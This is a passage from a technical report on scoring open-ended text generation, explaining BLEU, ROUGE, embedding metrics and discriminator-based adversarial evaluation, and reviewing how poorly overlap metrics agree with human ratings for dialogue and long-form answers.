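# Judging text generators with a trained human-or-machine classifier, and why BLEU and ROUGE fail for open-ended text

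## Open-ended text and the problem of scoring it

Natural language generation is the branch of computing that deals with programs that write text, such as translations, summaries, chat replies and stories. Developers need a way to score a program's output so they can tell whether a new version writes better than the last. Scoring is easy enough when a task has only one or a few right answers, but much of what people ask language models to write has no such answers. Researchers have tried two approaches to scoring this kind of text. One is to compare the output with something a person wrote. The other is to train a second program to tell the output apart from human writing, and to count how often that program is wrong.

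In this report, the *generator* is the model whose text is being evaluated. It receives a *prompt*, such as an email to answer, a sentence to translate or the opening line of a story, and produces an *output*. A *reference* is a text that a human wrote for the same prompt. An evaluator can compare the output with the reference.

### When many answers are right

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes *directed* from *open-ended* generation. In directed generation, such as translation or summarization, the output is a constrained transformation of the input. In open-ended generation, such as writing a story or continuing a passage, the input narrows the possibilities but leaves a great deal of freedom. Some tasks fall in between, such as a dialogue in which the user has a specific goal.

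Two competent translators of the same weather report will use many of the same words, but two good chat replies can have almost none in common. *A Review of Evaluation Techniques for Social Dialogue Systems* (Cercas Curry, Hastie and Rieser, 2017) gives the example of a user who asks whether the other party has read Murakami's new novel. The human reference is a no, followed by a question about what the book is about. The system's answer is "Yes, it wasn't my favourite but I still liked it." Both are good replies, although they contradict each other and share only the words "I" and "it".

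Even very short messages vary widely. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016), which describes Google's feature for suggesting brief answers to emails, reports that more than 40% of the messages in a sample of 10 million short email replies occurred only once.

How far apart are acceptable answers, then, in one task and another? Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026), in *One Reference or Many?*, put numbers on it. They took datasets with several references for each input and used a neural network to turn each reference into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. For the $N$ references to one input, they computed the similarity of every pair, divided the resulting $N \times N$ table by $N$, and took its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Their measure of spread is the entropy

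$$S = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i.$$

If all the references mean the same thing, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and $S$ is 0. If they have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is $1/N$ and $S$ reaches $\log_2 N$. In practice such a network scores even unrelated texts as somewhat similar, so Chitale and colleagues divided $S$ by its expected value for $N$ texts picked at random from the whole task.

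On this scale, translation scores 0.15, paraphrasing 0.35, peer reviews and image captions about 0.6, story generation 0.90, and dialogue 0.92. The dialogue score means that replies to the same message differ from each other almost as much as replies to different messages. The exact values depend on the network and the datasets, and they reflect differences in meaning, not wording (two translations can have the same meaning but use different words). Still, the gap between 0.15 and 0.92 is large enough that a scoring method that works for translation needs separate justification before anyone uses it for dialogue.

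### Why not just ask people?

The obvious way to judge a reply is to ask people to rate it. In a typical study, raters see the prompt and either score one output, say from 1 to 5, or pick the better of two. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, call human evaluation the field's de facto standard.

Human evaluation is slow and expensive. Cercas Curry and colleagues add that the ratings are subjective and the experiments need careful design. A developer who wants to compare fifty settings of a model overnight cannot recruit a panel of raters for each one. Raters also cannot read some text because it is private. Google encrypted the emails behind Smart Reply, and its engineers could inspect only aggregate statistics on anonymized sentences that many users had written. Kannan and Vinyals (2017), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, give this restriction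 as one reason to look for a score that a machine can compute without anybody reading the messages.

### How a generator picks its words

The same language model can generate text in more than one way. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every *token* (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. A separate rule, the *decoding* method, uses those probabilities to choose a token. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats.

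*How to generate text*, a tutorial by Hugging Face, which hosts open models, uses a toy example to show how much the output depends on the rule for choosing words. Suppose the text so far is "The". The model gives "nice" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4. The most likely next word is "woman" after "The nice", at 0.4, and "has" after "The dog", at 0.9.

- *Greedy search* takes the likeliest word at each step. It picks "nice" and then "woman", a sequence with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.
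- *Beam search* keeps several partial texts in play at once. With room for two, it holds on to both "The nice" and "The dog", extends each, and finds that "The dog has" is likelier overall, at 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. It can still miss the likeliest text of all, because it drops every partial text that falls outside the beam.
- *Sampling* draws each word at random in proportion to its probability. Over many runs it would write "The dog has" about 36% of the time, "The nice woman" 20% of the time, and something else in the remaining 44%.

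The differences look harmless over three words but not over a paragraph. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the start of an invented news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. With beam search, the continuation kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, and with plain sampling, it turned into gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros".

Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, explains why both choosing the most probable text and sampling can produce poor results. The most probable text is also the most predictable, so it tends to be short, bland or repetitive. When sampling, a model spreads a little probability over tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens. If their probabilities add up to 3% at each step, a text of 500 tokens is practically certain to contain at least one of them, and the model then continues as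 if that token belonged there.

Most current systems therefore sample from a trimmed distribution. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. *Nucleus* (or top-p) sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9 or 0.95, so it keeps fewer tokens when a few of them hold most of the probability. The *temperature* setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. According to Aboulalaâ, nucleus sampling is now the default in deployed chat systems, and developers have largely abandoned beam search for conversation and creative writing, though it remains excellent for translation.

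Much of the research on scoring dates from the years when greedy and beam search were still common for dialogue. This affects how to interpret the results, because a score measures a model and its decoding method together. Changing the decoding method can change the score a lot even if the model stays the same.

### Two kinds of automatic score

A *word-overlap metric* scores an output by the words or *n-grams* (runs of n consecutive words) it shares with one or more references. The best known are BLEU (2002), which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE (2004), which was made for summarization. They rest on the assumption that an output is better the closer it is to what a person wrote. They are simple to run and need little computation, and Oliva and colleagues consider them especially useful where the output has to match the reference closely. They are a problem for chat because a good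 answer, like the Murakami reply, can share almost nothing with the reference. Kannan and Vinyals note that two equally good replies may not have a single n-gram in common. Collecting more references helps somewhat, but *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (2025) points out that a limited number can hardly cover the space of possible outputs in an open-ended task.

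The second family of scores uses a *binary classifier* instead of comparing the text with a particular reference. A binary classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into two classes, as a spam filter does with email. The builder gives it many labeled examples, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its own labels mostly match the given ones. Here the two classes are human text and the generator's text, and the classifier is called a *discriminator*. If it can tell the two apart, it must have detected some difference between them, so the generator scores well when it cannot. This method is called *adversarial evaluation*, and its usual measure, *adversarial success*, is the share of texts that the discriminator labels wrongly.

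The discriminator has to be tested on texts it did not see in training, because a large classifier can memorize its training examples and label them all correctly without learning anything that applies to other text. The evaluator therefore sets aside some human and machine texts before training and measures accuracy only on this *held-out* portion. If it contains equal numbers of each kind, guessing will be right about half the time, so 50% is the accuracy to expect when the generator's text is indistinguishable from human writing.

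The idea goes back to the Turing test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a party game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In later versions, the interrogator usually has to decide which of two partners is the human.

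Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, replaced the human judge in Turing's test with a machine because they thought having people talk to a model and judge it took too much time and money. Turing's interrogator can ask follow-up questions, whereas a discriminator only reads finished text. But a discriminator may have been trained on thousands of labelled samples from the generator it is judging, and it can pick up statistical patterns that no human reader would notice. Success against one kind of judge therefore does not carry over to the other. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, cite experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen in which judges took GPT-4.5, prompted to play a persona, for the human in 73% of games. We can't tell from that figure how the same model would do against a trained classifier.

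### Testing the score itself

Researchers usually test whether an automatic metric is any good by comparing it with human judgment. They compute the metric for outputs that people have already rated and see whether the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. A correlation coefficient measures that agreement, and papers in this field mostly report one of two.

Pearson's coefficient measures how close the relation comes to a straight line. With $x_i$ for the metric's scores, $y_i$ for the human ratings and bars for averages, it is

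$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}.$$

Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient applies the same calculation to ranks, so it measures only how closely the two lists agree on order. Suppose four chatbots have average human ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a metric gives them 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.40. Spearman's coefficient is 1 because the order is the same. Pearson's is about 0.81, because the metric gives the first three chatbots nearly the same score and the fourth a much higher one. A developer could use this metric to pick the best chatbot, but not to tell how much better it is than the others.

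The result also depends on how researchers group the scores before correlating them. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes several groupings, and the most important difference here is between scoring single outputs and scoring whole systems. In one dialogue dataset from the study, five systems each answer the same 60 prompts. A researcher can pool all 300 replies and correlate 300 pairs of scores, or correlate the scores of the five replies to each prompt and average the 60 results. Both methods test whether the metric scores better replies higher than worse ones. The researcher can also average each system's scores first and correlate the five averages, which tests whether the metric scores better systems higher than worse ones.

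Ranking systems is often easier than judging individual replies, because averaging cancels out the metric's mistakes unless they are mostly in the same direction. A metric may therefore rank systems well and still be nearly useless for judging any one reply. But five averages are weak evidence. In *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (2024), the number of systems per condition ranged from 2 to 20, and the smaller numbers were sometimes too few for a statistically significant result. The method of calculating the correlation also matters. When Gao and colleagues tried twelve combinations of grouping and coefficient on one set of rated summaries, no two ranked the competing metrics identically. A statement that a metric "correlates at 0.5 with human judgment" is hard to interpret without knowing which combination produced it.

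The human ratings need some scrutiny too, because raters disagree with each other and their marks depend on the question they are asked. The same dialogue dataset has separate ratings for whether a reply is natural, engaging or faithful to the context, and a metric can correlate with one of these ratings but not another.

BLEU and ROUGE can score each reply separately, so they are well suited to tests of correlation with human ratings. A discriminator's accuracy is calculated over a whole batch of texts, so it can only be used to compare systems. To compare a discriminator with human ratings reply by reply, a researcher has to use the probability it assigns to each text being human-written.

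## How BLEU and ROUGE work, and where their assumption breaks

Developers of translation systems at IBM wanted to know every day whether their latest change had helped, but human evaluations took weeks or months. In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed an inexpensive automatic substitute, which counts the n-grams that a machine translation shares with professional human translations.

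### BLEU

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's words that also occur in a reference. Precision alone is easy to cheat. If the reference is "The cat is on the mat", the output "the the the the the the the" has a precision of 7/7, because all seven words occur in the reference. BLEU therefore *clips* the count, crediting a word at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

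Longer n-grams work the same way. For a test set of outputs $C$, each with its own references $R$, the clipped precision for n-grams of length $n$ is

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{C} \sum_{g \in C} \min\big(\text{count}_C(g),\ \max_R \text{count}_R(g)\big)}{\sum_{C} \sum_{g \in C} \text{count}_C(g)},$$

where $g$ runs over the different n-grams in an output. The denominator counts n-grams in the outputs, not in the references. According to Papineni and colleagues, matches of single words mostly reflect whether the translation has the right content, and longer matches reflect whether it is fluent.

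The precision of $n$-gram matches falls roughly exponentially as $n$ grows, so single-word precision would dominate an ordinary average. BLEU uses the geometric mean instead, normally over $n$ = 1 to 4.

Very short outputs need separate treatment. The output "of the" has perfect precision against any reference that contains that phrase. The usual remedy is to measure recall as well, meaning the share of the reference that the output covers, but recall misbehaves when there are several references. Given "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output "I always invariably perpetually do" covers the most reference words and is the worst translation. So BLEU has a *brevity penalty* in place of recall. With $c$ for the total length of the outputs and $r$ for the total length of the references closest to them in length,

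$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases} \qquad \text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Outputs half as long as their references lose almost two thirds of their score, because $e^{-1}$ is about 0.37.

The sums in $p_n$ run over the whole test set because Papineni and colleagues did not intend BLEU for single sentences. A system that writes the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" scores much lower if every reference says "economy of East Asia", but they expected such accidents to cancel out over hundreds of sentences. The geometric mean is also zero whenever one of the four precisions is zero, which almost never happens across 500 translated sentences but is normal for one chat reply. Programs that score single sentences usually avoid this by adding a small constant, which is called smoothing. *How NOT To Evaluate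 Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) applied smoothed BLEU-4 to individual chat replies, and only four scored above one billionth.

A BLEU score means little on its own. For example, one human translator's translations of about 500 sentences scored 0.2571 against two references and 0.3468 against four.

### ROUGE

With a summary, the main worry is that it leaves out something important, so Chin-Yew Lin, who devised ROUGE, started from recall. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains:

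$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\sum_{g \in R} \min\big(\text{count}_R(g),\ \text{count}_C(g)\big)}{\sum_{g \in R} \text{count}_R(g)}.$$

The numerator is the same clipped count that BLEU uses with a single reference. Only the denominator differs.

ROUGE-L drops the fixed length $n$ and looks for the *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If its length is $\ell$, the output has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, then precision is $P = \ell/c$, recall is $R = \ell/r$, and

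$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{R + \beta^2 P}.$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With $\beta = 1$, the formula is the unweighted harmonic mean of the two.

### A worked example

Liu and colleagues give an example conversation in which one friend asks what the other wants to do tonight, and the other suggests a movie. The human reference for the next turn is "nah i hate that stuff let's do something active" (punctuation removed). A model replies "oh sure heard the film about turing is out". This is a good answer, but it shares no words with the reference, so every count of matching words or phrases in BLEU and ROUGE is zero.

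Changing the last word of the reference to "stuff" gives "nah i hate that stuff let's do something stuff", which is broken English. Only one of the two occurrences of "stuff" counts as a match, so eight of the nine words match and $p_1$ is 8/9. Only the last n-gram of each length fails to match, so $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ are 7/8, 6/7 and 5/6. The product of the four is 5/9. The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty, and BLEU-4 is $(5/9)^{1/4}$, or about 0.86. The longest common subsequence has eight words, so ROUGE-L is 8/9. The table also shows two more variants, with "dislike" and "love" in place of "hate".

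| Reply | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| oh sure heard the film about turing is out | 0 | 0 |
| nah i hate that stuff let's do something *stuff* | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| nah i *dislike* that stuff let's do something active | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| nah i *love* that stuff let's do something active | 0.66 | 0.89 |

### Many valid replies, one reference

Overlap scores came to dialogue partly because researchers first treated replying as a kind of translation. Liu and colleagues mention that in 2011 Alan Ritter and others built a system that "translated" a tweet into a reply, and scored it with BLEU. But overlap with one good answer is informative only if good answers resemble each other, and good replies to a tweet tend to vary more than good translations of a sentence. If a good reply overlaps with the reference as little as a bad one does, BLEU can't distinguish them.

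Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, measured how much human answers differ in wording. For four tasks, they collected datasets with at least five human texts per input and computed the share of n-grams that did not match between pairs of texts for the same input. Translations and simplified sentences differed least, while dialogue replies differed most, with many pairs having no words in common. The dialogue figures may somewhat overstate the variety of ordinary conversation, because the same person often wrote several of the replies and could avoid repeating themselves, and because the instructions ruled out short generic replies such as "Sure".

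Because human replies overlap so little, a human reply scores badly when another human's reply is the reference. In *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) scored four dialogue models and a set of human replies on everyday conversations, with one reference each. The human replies got a BLEU-2 (BLEU with single words and pairs only) of 0.051, while three of the four models scored between 0.052 and 0.066. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that those three models, all small by today's standards, wrote better replies than people.

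The same thing happens with longer texts. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that answers questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Its answers scored 24.4 on ROUGE-L (on a scale of 0 to 100), while the longest human answer to each question, scored against the other human answers, got 21.2. But when people compared the two answers, 68% of the judgments favored the human answer and 14% the system's. Part of the low human score may come from Reddit users reading earlier answers and choosing to say something different, but lowering the score for this is still a flaw in the metric, because adding something new doesn't make an answer worse.

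### What the count leaves out

In the table, "dislike" nearly preserves the meaning of the reference and "love" reverses it, but their scores are identical. BLEU's penalty for a wrong word depends on the word's position and the length of the text. Changing one word in the middle of a 20-word sentence breaks the match for one word, two pairs, three triples and four 4-grams. This leaves a BLEU-4 of about 0.86, whether the change fixes a typo or reverses the meaning. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006), found an example in a translation contest. The references said that an Iranian minister would boycott a conference. One system wrote that he "will not attend", and judges gave it 5 and 4 out of 5 for conveying the meaning. Another system's garbled sentence didn't convey the boycott at all and got 3 and 2. The two had similar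 numbers of matching n-grams.

*Word order.* BLEU accounts for word order only through matching n-grams. You can cut a sentence between any two neighboring words that don't match a pair in a reference, then shuffle the pieces without losing a match. A sentence of $k$ words with $b$ matching pairs has $k - b$ pieces, so $(k-b)!$ arrangements score about the same. Callison-Burch and colleagues worked this out for a translated sentence with 18 tokens and 10 matching pairs, which gives 8!, or 40,320. The number shrinks as translations get closer to their references, so this matters less for good translation systems than it did in 2006. In dialogue the number stays large, because even excellent replies match few pairs. The reply about the Turing film has nine words and no matches, and all 362,880 orderings of it score zero.

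BLEU and ROUGE give informative words no extra weight, so leaving out a name or a verb lowers the score no more than leaving out "the". With a single reference, being specific can even lower the expected score. If the reference is a random draw from all the replies people might have given, then, ignoring clipping, an output's expected single-word precision is the average chance that the reference contains each of its words. The word "i" might be in a third of all replies and "turing" in almost none, so a generator can raise its expected score by choosing common words, however uninformative they are. Gupta and colleagues warn that single-reference scores may favor models that answer "I don't know" to everything.

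*Length.* Liu and colleagues split 100 rated Twitter replies by how much they differed in length from the reference. Replies within about six words of it averaged 0.17 on BLEU-1 and the others 0.10, although people rated the two groups almost the same, at 2.66 and 2.57 out of 5. When references are long, longer answers often score higher on ROUGE-L, because an extra word can lengthen the common subsequence but never shorten it. Krishna and colleagues exploited this by submitting the question itself, repeated five times, as the answer. This scored 20.0 on their validation questions, while two published systems that looked up Wikipedia passages before answering scored 16.1 and 18.5.

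Neither formula uses the prompt. This does no harm as long as good outputs stay near the reference, because a text close to a relevant answer is probably relevant too. But the Turing reply is sensible because "film" connects to the friend's suggestion of a movie, and the reference mentions neither. Krishna and colleagues also answered each question with a randomly chosen answer to another question. These answers had the right style but were completely off topic, and they scored 16.2, slightly more than the weaker of the two published systems.

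*Variety.* A developer normally scores one output per prompt, which reveals nothing about what else the generator might have written. When Giulianelli and colleagues drew many outputs for each prompt, they found that their models varied more than people do in stories and dialogue, and less than people do in translation and simplification. Neither problem would show up in an ordinary BLEU score. Overlap can measure variety if there are several outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and several references $r_1, \dots, r_M$ for each prompt. Gupta and colleagues find the best-matching output for each reference and average the results:

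$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \max_{i}\, d(y_i, r_j),$$

where $d$ is BLEU or any other similarity score. A generator that repeats itself will match a few references and miss the rest.

### How many references would be enough?

An obvious fix is to collect more references, and Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to use several. Gupta and colleagues tested this by asking crowd workers for four additional replies to each conversation. In one example, a customer asks for the check, and the model replies that it will grab it and be right back. The single original reference was a waiter asking how everything was, and the model's BLEU-2 score was 0.03. The new references included "i'll be right back with it", and the score rose to 0.33. Over the whole test set, the added references moved human replies from fourth place out of five to first, with a score of 0.164 against 0.106 for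 the best model. The comparison may favor the human replies a little, because each worker wrote four replies to a conversation, so a reply and its references could come from the same person.

So more references do help, but the number needed depends on how open the task is. Suppose a prompt has $K$ equally common kinds of good reply, and a good output scores well only if at least one reference is of the same kind. With $N$ references drawn at random, the chance of that is

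$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{N}.$$

If good replies fall into 10 equally likely kinds, 22 references give a good output a 90% chance of finding a match. With 100 kinds it takes 230 references, and with 1,000 kinds it takes 2,302. The entropy of $K$ equally likely kinds is $\log_2 K$ bits, so every extra bit doubles the number of references needed. The test set that Gupta and colleagues used has 6,740 conversation contexts, so 230 replies for each would total about 1.55 million.

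Nobody knows $K$ for ordinary conversation. We can't get it from the entropy that Chitale and colleagues measured, because the entropy of $N$ references never exceeds $\log_2 N$, however many other replies people could have written. The sample of 10 million Smart Reply emails, over 40% of them unique, gives a rough idea of the scale. By the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, that share is about the chance that the next message will be new, so even 10 million references would leave some 40% of human replies without an exact match. This figure overstates the problem, because overlap scores don't need an exact match and the emails answered many different prompts, but it still suggests that a handful of references covers very little of what people might say.

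Gupta and colleagues, however, found that agreement with human ratings rose quickly up to three to five references, then slowly, and leveled off at about eight. They concluded that four to eight references cover the space of replies well enough. But agreement was still low when it leveled off, and full coverage is not the only possible reason. As they point out, "Would you like to dance?" has few possible answers, while "What did you do yesterday?" has a great many. A few references would be enough for the first type of prompt but would barely help with the second, so the average over both would level off early. The Reddit questions support this less optimistic reading, because copying the question still beat real systems even with about 12 human answers per question.

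Adding references can also create false matches. BLEU pools n-grams from all of them, so a translation can earn credit for both "carry" and "take" when the original had only one verb. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that this risk grows with every reference. Scoring against the closest single reference, as Gupta and colleagues did, avoids this mixing, but it also raises the scores of dull replies.

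### Where the assumption holds

In translation, good answers are similar to each other. Papineni and colleagues tried keeping only one of four references, chosen at random for each news story. The BLEU ranking of their five translators, two humans and three machines, didn't change. They concluded that one reference per sentence may be enough if the test set is large and the references don't all come from the same translator.

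Even for machine translation, Callison-Burch and colleagues accept BLEU only for tracking changes to one system, comparing systems that work in similar ways, and, until something better comes along, tuning a model's settings. They advise against using it to compare systems built on very different principles, which may produce different but equally good wordings.

Some dialogue systems are closer to translation than to chat. In a restaurant-booking service, one component may select the facts to convey, such as that a place is cheap and in the city center, and another only has to put them into words. Liu and colleagues expect BLEU to work better for this second step, but say this would need to be tested. Stories are harder to classify this way. Giulianelli and colleagues found that different writers' stories for the same prompt had similar grammatical patterns, but their words and meanings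 varied nearly as much as in dialogue.

### Comparing meanings instead of words

BLEU and ROUGE fail partly because people can say the same thing in different words. A better measure of similarity would solve that part of the problem, and *embedding-based* metrics try to provide one. They represent each word as a vector learned from how people use the word in large amounts of text, so that "dislike" lies near "hate". The simplest version averages the vectors of the words in the output, does the same for the reference, and measures the angle between the two averages.

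These metrics can give credit for synonyms, but they can give little to the Turing reply, which accepts the suggestion of a movie while the reference rejects it. *Better Automatic Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems with Contextualized Embeddings* (Ghazarian et al., 2019) gives another example, in which someone asks a shopper what they are shopping for. The reference answer is a gift for the speaker's mother, and the model's answer is some new clothes. Even a perfect measure of meaning would take points off the model's answer because it differs in meaning from the reference.

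Metrics based on simple embeddings also make mistakes. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a Twitter user says they have never felt more sad, and the proposed reply is "i'm just so happy for you". The embedding metrics gave this reply a high score, probably because "happy" lies near "welcome" in the reference reply and both texts contain "i" several times. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, one model scored higher than the human replies on two embedding metrics, even with multiple references.

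Ghazarian and colleagues used a stronger network, BERT, whose vectors for a word depend on the sentence around it. They trained a model to score how well a reply fits the prompt without a reference, and combined that score with a BERT-based comparison to the reference. On 300 rated replies, adding the reference comparison lowered the correlation with human ratings from 0.55 to 0.49. The drop is small for a sample of that size, and an earlier study of the same design found that the reference helped.

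## How well overlap scores agree with human ratings

Many studies have compared BLEU and ROUGE scores with human ratings, usually by correlating the two. For open-ended text, most found weak agreement, so the metrics' flaws matter in practice. Most of these studies date from 2015 to 2022 and used systems far less capable than today's, so their numbers may not apply to current systems.

### Single chat replies

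Liu and colleagues published the best-known study in 2016. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a corpus of technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system, and gave each conversation five possible replies. One was a random line from elsewhere in the test set, two came from systems that look up an existing reply, one from a neural network that composes its own, and a person wrote the fifth. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated all 100 replies in each corpus from 1 to 5 for how well they fit the conversation. Liu and colleagues dropped two raters who agreed poorly with the rest, then correlated each metric's scores with the other 23 raters' ratings.

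| Spearman correlation with human ratings | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the metrics' correlations with human ratings on Ubuntu is statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that a correct Ubuntu reply often needs specific technical words that the models were unlikely to produce, and that good replies may vary more on Ubuntu than on Twitter.

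With a sample of only 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval for BLEU-4's correlation of 0.34 runs from about 0.15 to 0.50, and the interval for ROUGE's 0.12 runs from about −0.08 to 0.31. The intervals overlap, so the study doesn't establish that BLEU-4 is better than ROUGE for tweets. The true intervals are probably wider, because the 100 replies answer only 20 conversations. But even the top of BLEU-4's range is far below the agreement between the two halves of the raters.

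Noise in the ratings explains almost none of the gap between the metrics' correlations and a perfect 1. Random disagreement among raters lowers every correlation with their average, but here the effect is small. If the averages of two halves of a panel correlate at $h$, the reliability of the full panel's average is $2h/(1+h)$, and the expected correlation of even a perfect metric with that average is at most the square root of the reliability. With $h = 0.95$, this limit is about 0.99. The replies ranged from random lines to ones written for the conversation, and such a wide spread of quality usually raises correlations, so the choice of replies should have helped the metrics.

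To find out where BLEU's modest agreement with human ratings on Twitter came from, Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the") and recomputed the scores. BLEU-2's Spearman correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20, and its Pearson correlation from 0.39 to 0.13. Some of the agreement had come from words and punctuation that add little to a reply's meaning. BLEU also differs from human ratings because it is sensitive to length, which barely affected how people rated these replies.

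Nearly all the replies scored practically zero on BLEU-4. Smoothing still ranks these scores by matches of single words and word pairs, so Spearman's coefficient is almost the same as for BLEU-2, but Pearson's is only 0.14. Liu and colleagues call BLEU-4 a scaled, noisy version of BLEU-2 on this data and recommend BLEU-2 to anyone who insists on using BLEU for dialogue.

### More references, and references with grades

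Extra references make BLEU fairer to unusual replies and improve its agreement with people. Gupta and colleagues took five replies to each of 100 everyday conversations and had five crowd workers rate each reply. Going from one reference to five raised BLEU-2's Spearman correlation with the ratings from 0.03 to 0.21, and ROUGE-L's from 0.07 to 0.22. A correlation of 0.21 still means that BLEU-2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how people ranked the replies.

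The same experiment tested whether overlap can measure variety. Workers saw several replies from one model to the same conversation and rated how much the appropriate ones differed in meaning. The recall formula that averages the best BLEU-2 match for each reference correlated with these ratings at 0.21. Distinct-2, a popular measure that counts different word pairs and uses no references, correlated at −0.13, and a model can score well on it with varied replies that make no sense.

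Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) tried a more elaborate remedy in *deltaBLEU*. They searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for messages and replies similar to those in their test set, took up to 15 of the replies as extra references, and asked people to grade how well each one fit the new conversation. They converted the grades to weights $w_R$ between −1 and 1. For the message "aww, i can imagine their disappointment", the reply "they were very disappointed!!!" got a weight of 0.6, and "the weather in russia is very cool" got −0.7.

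DeltaBLEU keeps the rest of BLEU and changes only the precision:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{C} \sum_{g \in C} \max_{R \ni g} \big[ w_R \min(\text{count}_C(g), \text{count}_R(g)) \big]}{\sum_{C} \sum_{g \in C} \max_R \big[ w_R\, \text{count}_C(g) \big]}.$$

Each matching n-gram gets the weight of the best reference that contains it. An n-gram that occurs only in bad references lowers the score. If every weight is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary BLEU.

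Galley and colleagues tested deltaBLEU, a version of BLEU that weights each reference reply by its human rating. They took seven systems of the time, six based on machine translation methods and one that replied at random, and compared two at a time on blocks of 100 replies to see whether a bigger difference in the metric went with a bigger difference in human ratings. BLEU with one reference had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.34). Adding all the retrieved references raised it to 0.32, and weighting them raised it to 0.48 (0.42 to 0.55). Ordinary BLEU with only the well-rated references reached 0.34, slightly better than with all of them, because it gives a match with a bad reference as much credit as a match with a good one.

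DeltaBLEU's improvement came from having people grade every reference, which they would have to do again for a new test set. Liu and colleagues considered such annotation often infeasible.

### Comparing whole chatbots

Galley and colleagues found that correlations between overlap scores and human ratings rose as they went from single replies to blocks of 100. This is as expected if averaging cancels random errors, but averaging can't cancel an error that always favors the same kind of system.

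*Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (Ji, Graham and colleagues, 2022) suggests that overlap scores can have this sort of error. The researchers had crowd workers chat with a bot for at least ten messages and then rate the conversation on seven scales, including how interesting, fluent and repetitive the bot was. To catch careless workers, they included a bot that gave random, garbled replies, and they discarded the ratings of anyone who didn't score it clearly below the others. When they repeated the whole experiment with new conversations, the average scores correlated with the first set at 0.97, so the human ranking was very stable.

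The overlap scores nearly reversed the human ranking. Across the chatbots, BLEU-4 correlated with the human scores at −0.88, ROUGE-L at −0.80 and BLEU-1 at −0.71.

The ten chatbots were five models, each tested with and without an invented personality. If the ten count as independent, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.88 runs from about −0.97 to −0.57. If the two versions of each model are so alike that they count as one, the interval stretches almost to zero. People also rated live conversations on topics they chose, whereas Ji and colleagues computed BLEU and ROUGE on the fixed test set of ConvAI2, an earlier chatbot competition. The result shows that someone who picked a chatbot by its test-set BLEU would probably have picked one of the worst, but because the texts differ, it doesn't show that BLEU gives good replies low scores.

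In the human ranking, the top six places went to chatbots that choose from lines people have written, and the bottom four to chatbots that compose replies word by word. This split probably explains the correlation. Models of the second type were known at the time for safe, generic replies, and common words raise the expected overlap with any reference. If so, the correlation mostly reflects one difference between the two groups and is weak evidence of how BLEU would rank chatbots within either group. Ji and colleagues warn that ConvAI2 may have eliminated its best system before anyone talked to it, because the contest used automatic metrics to decide which entries people would evaluate.

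### Tasks with less freedom

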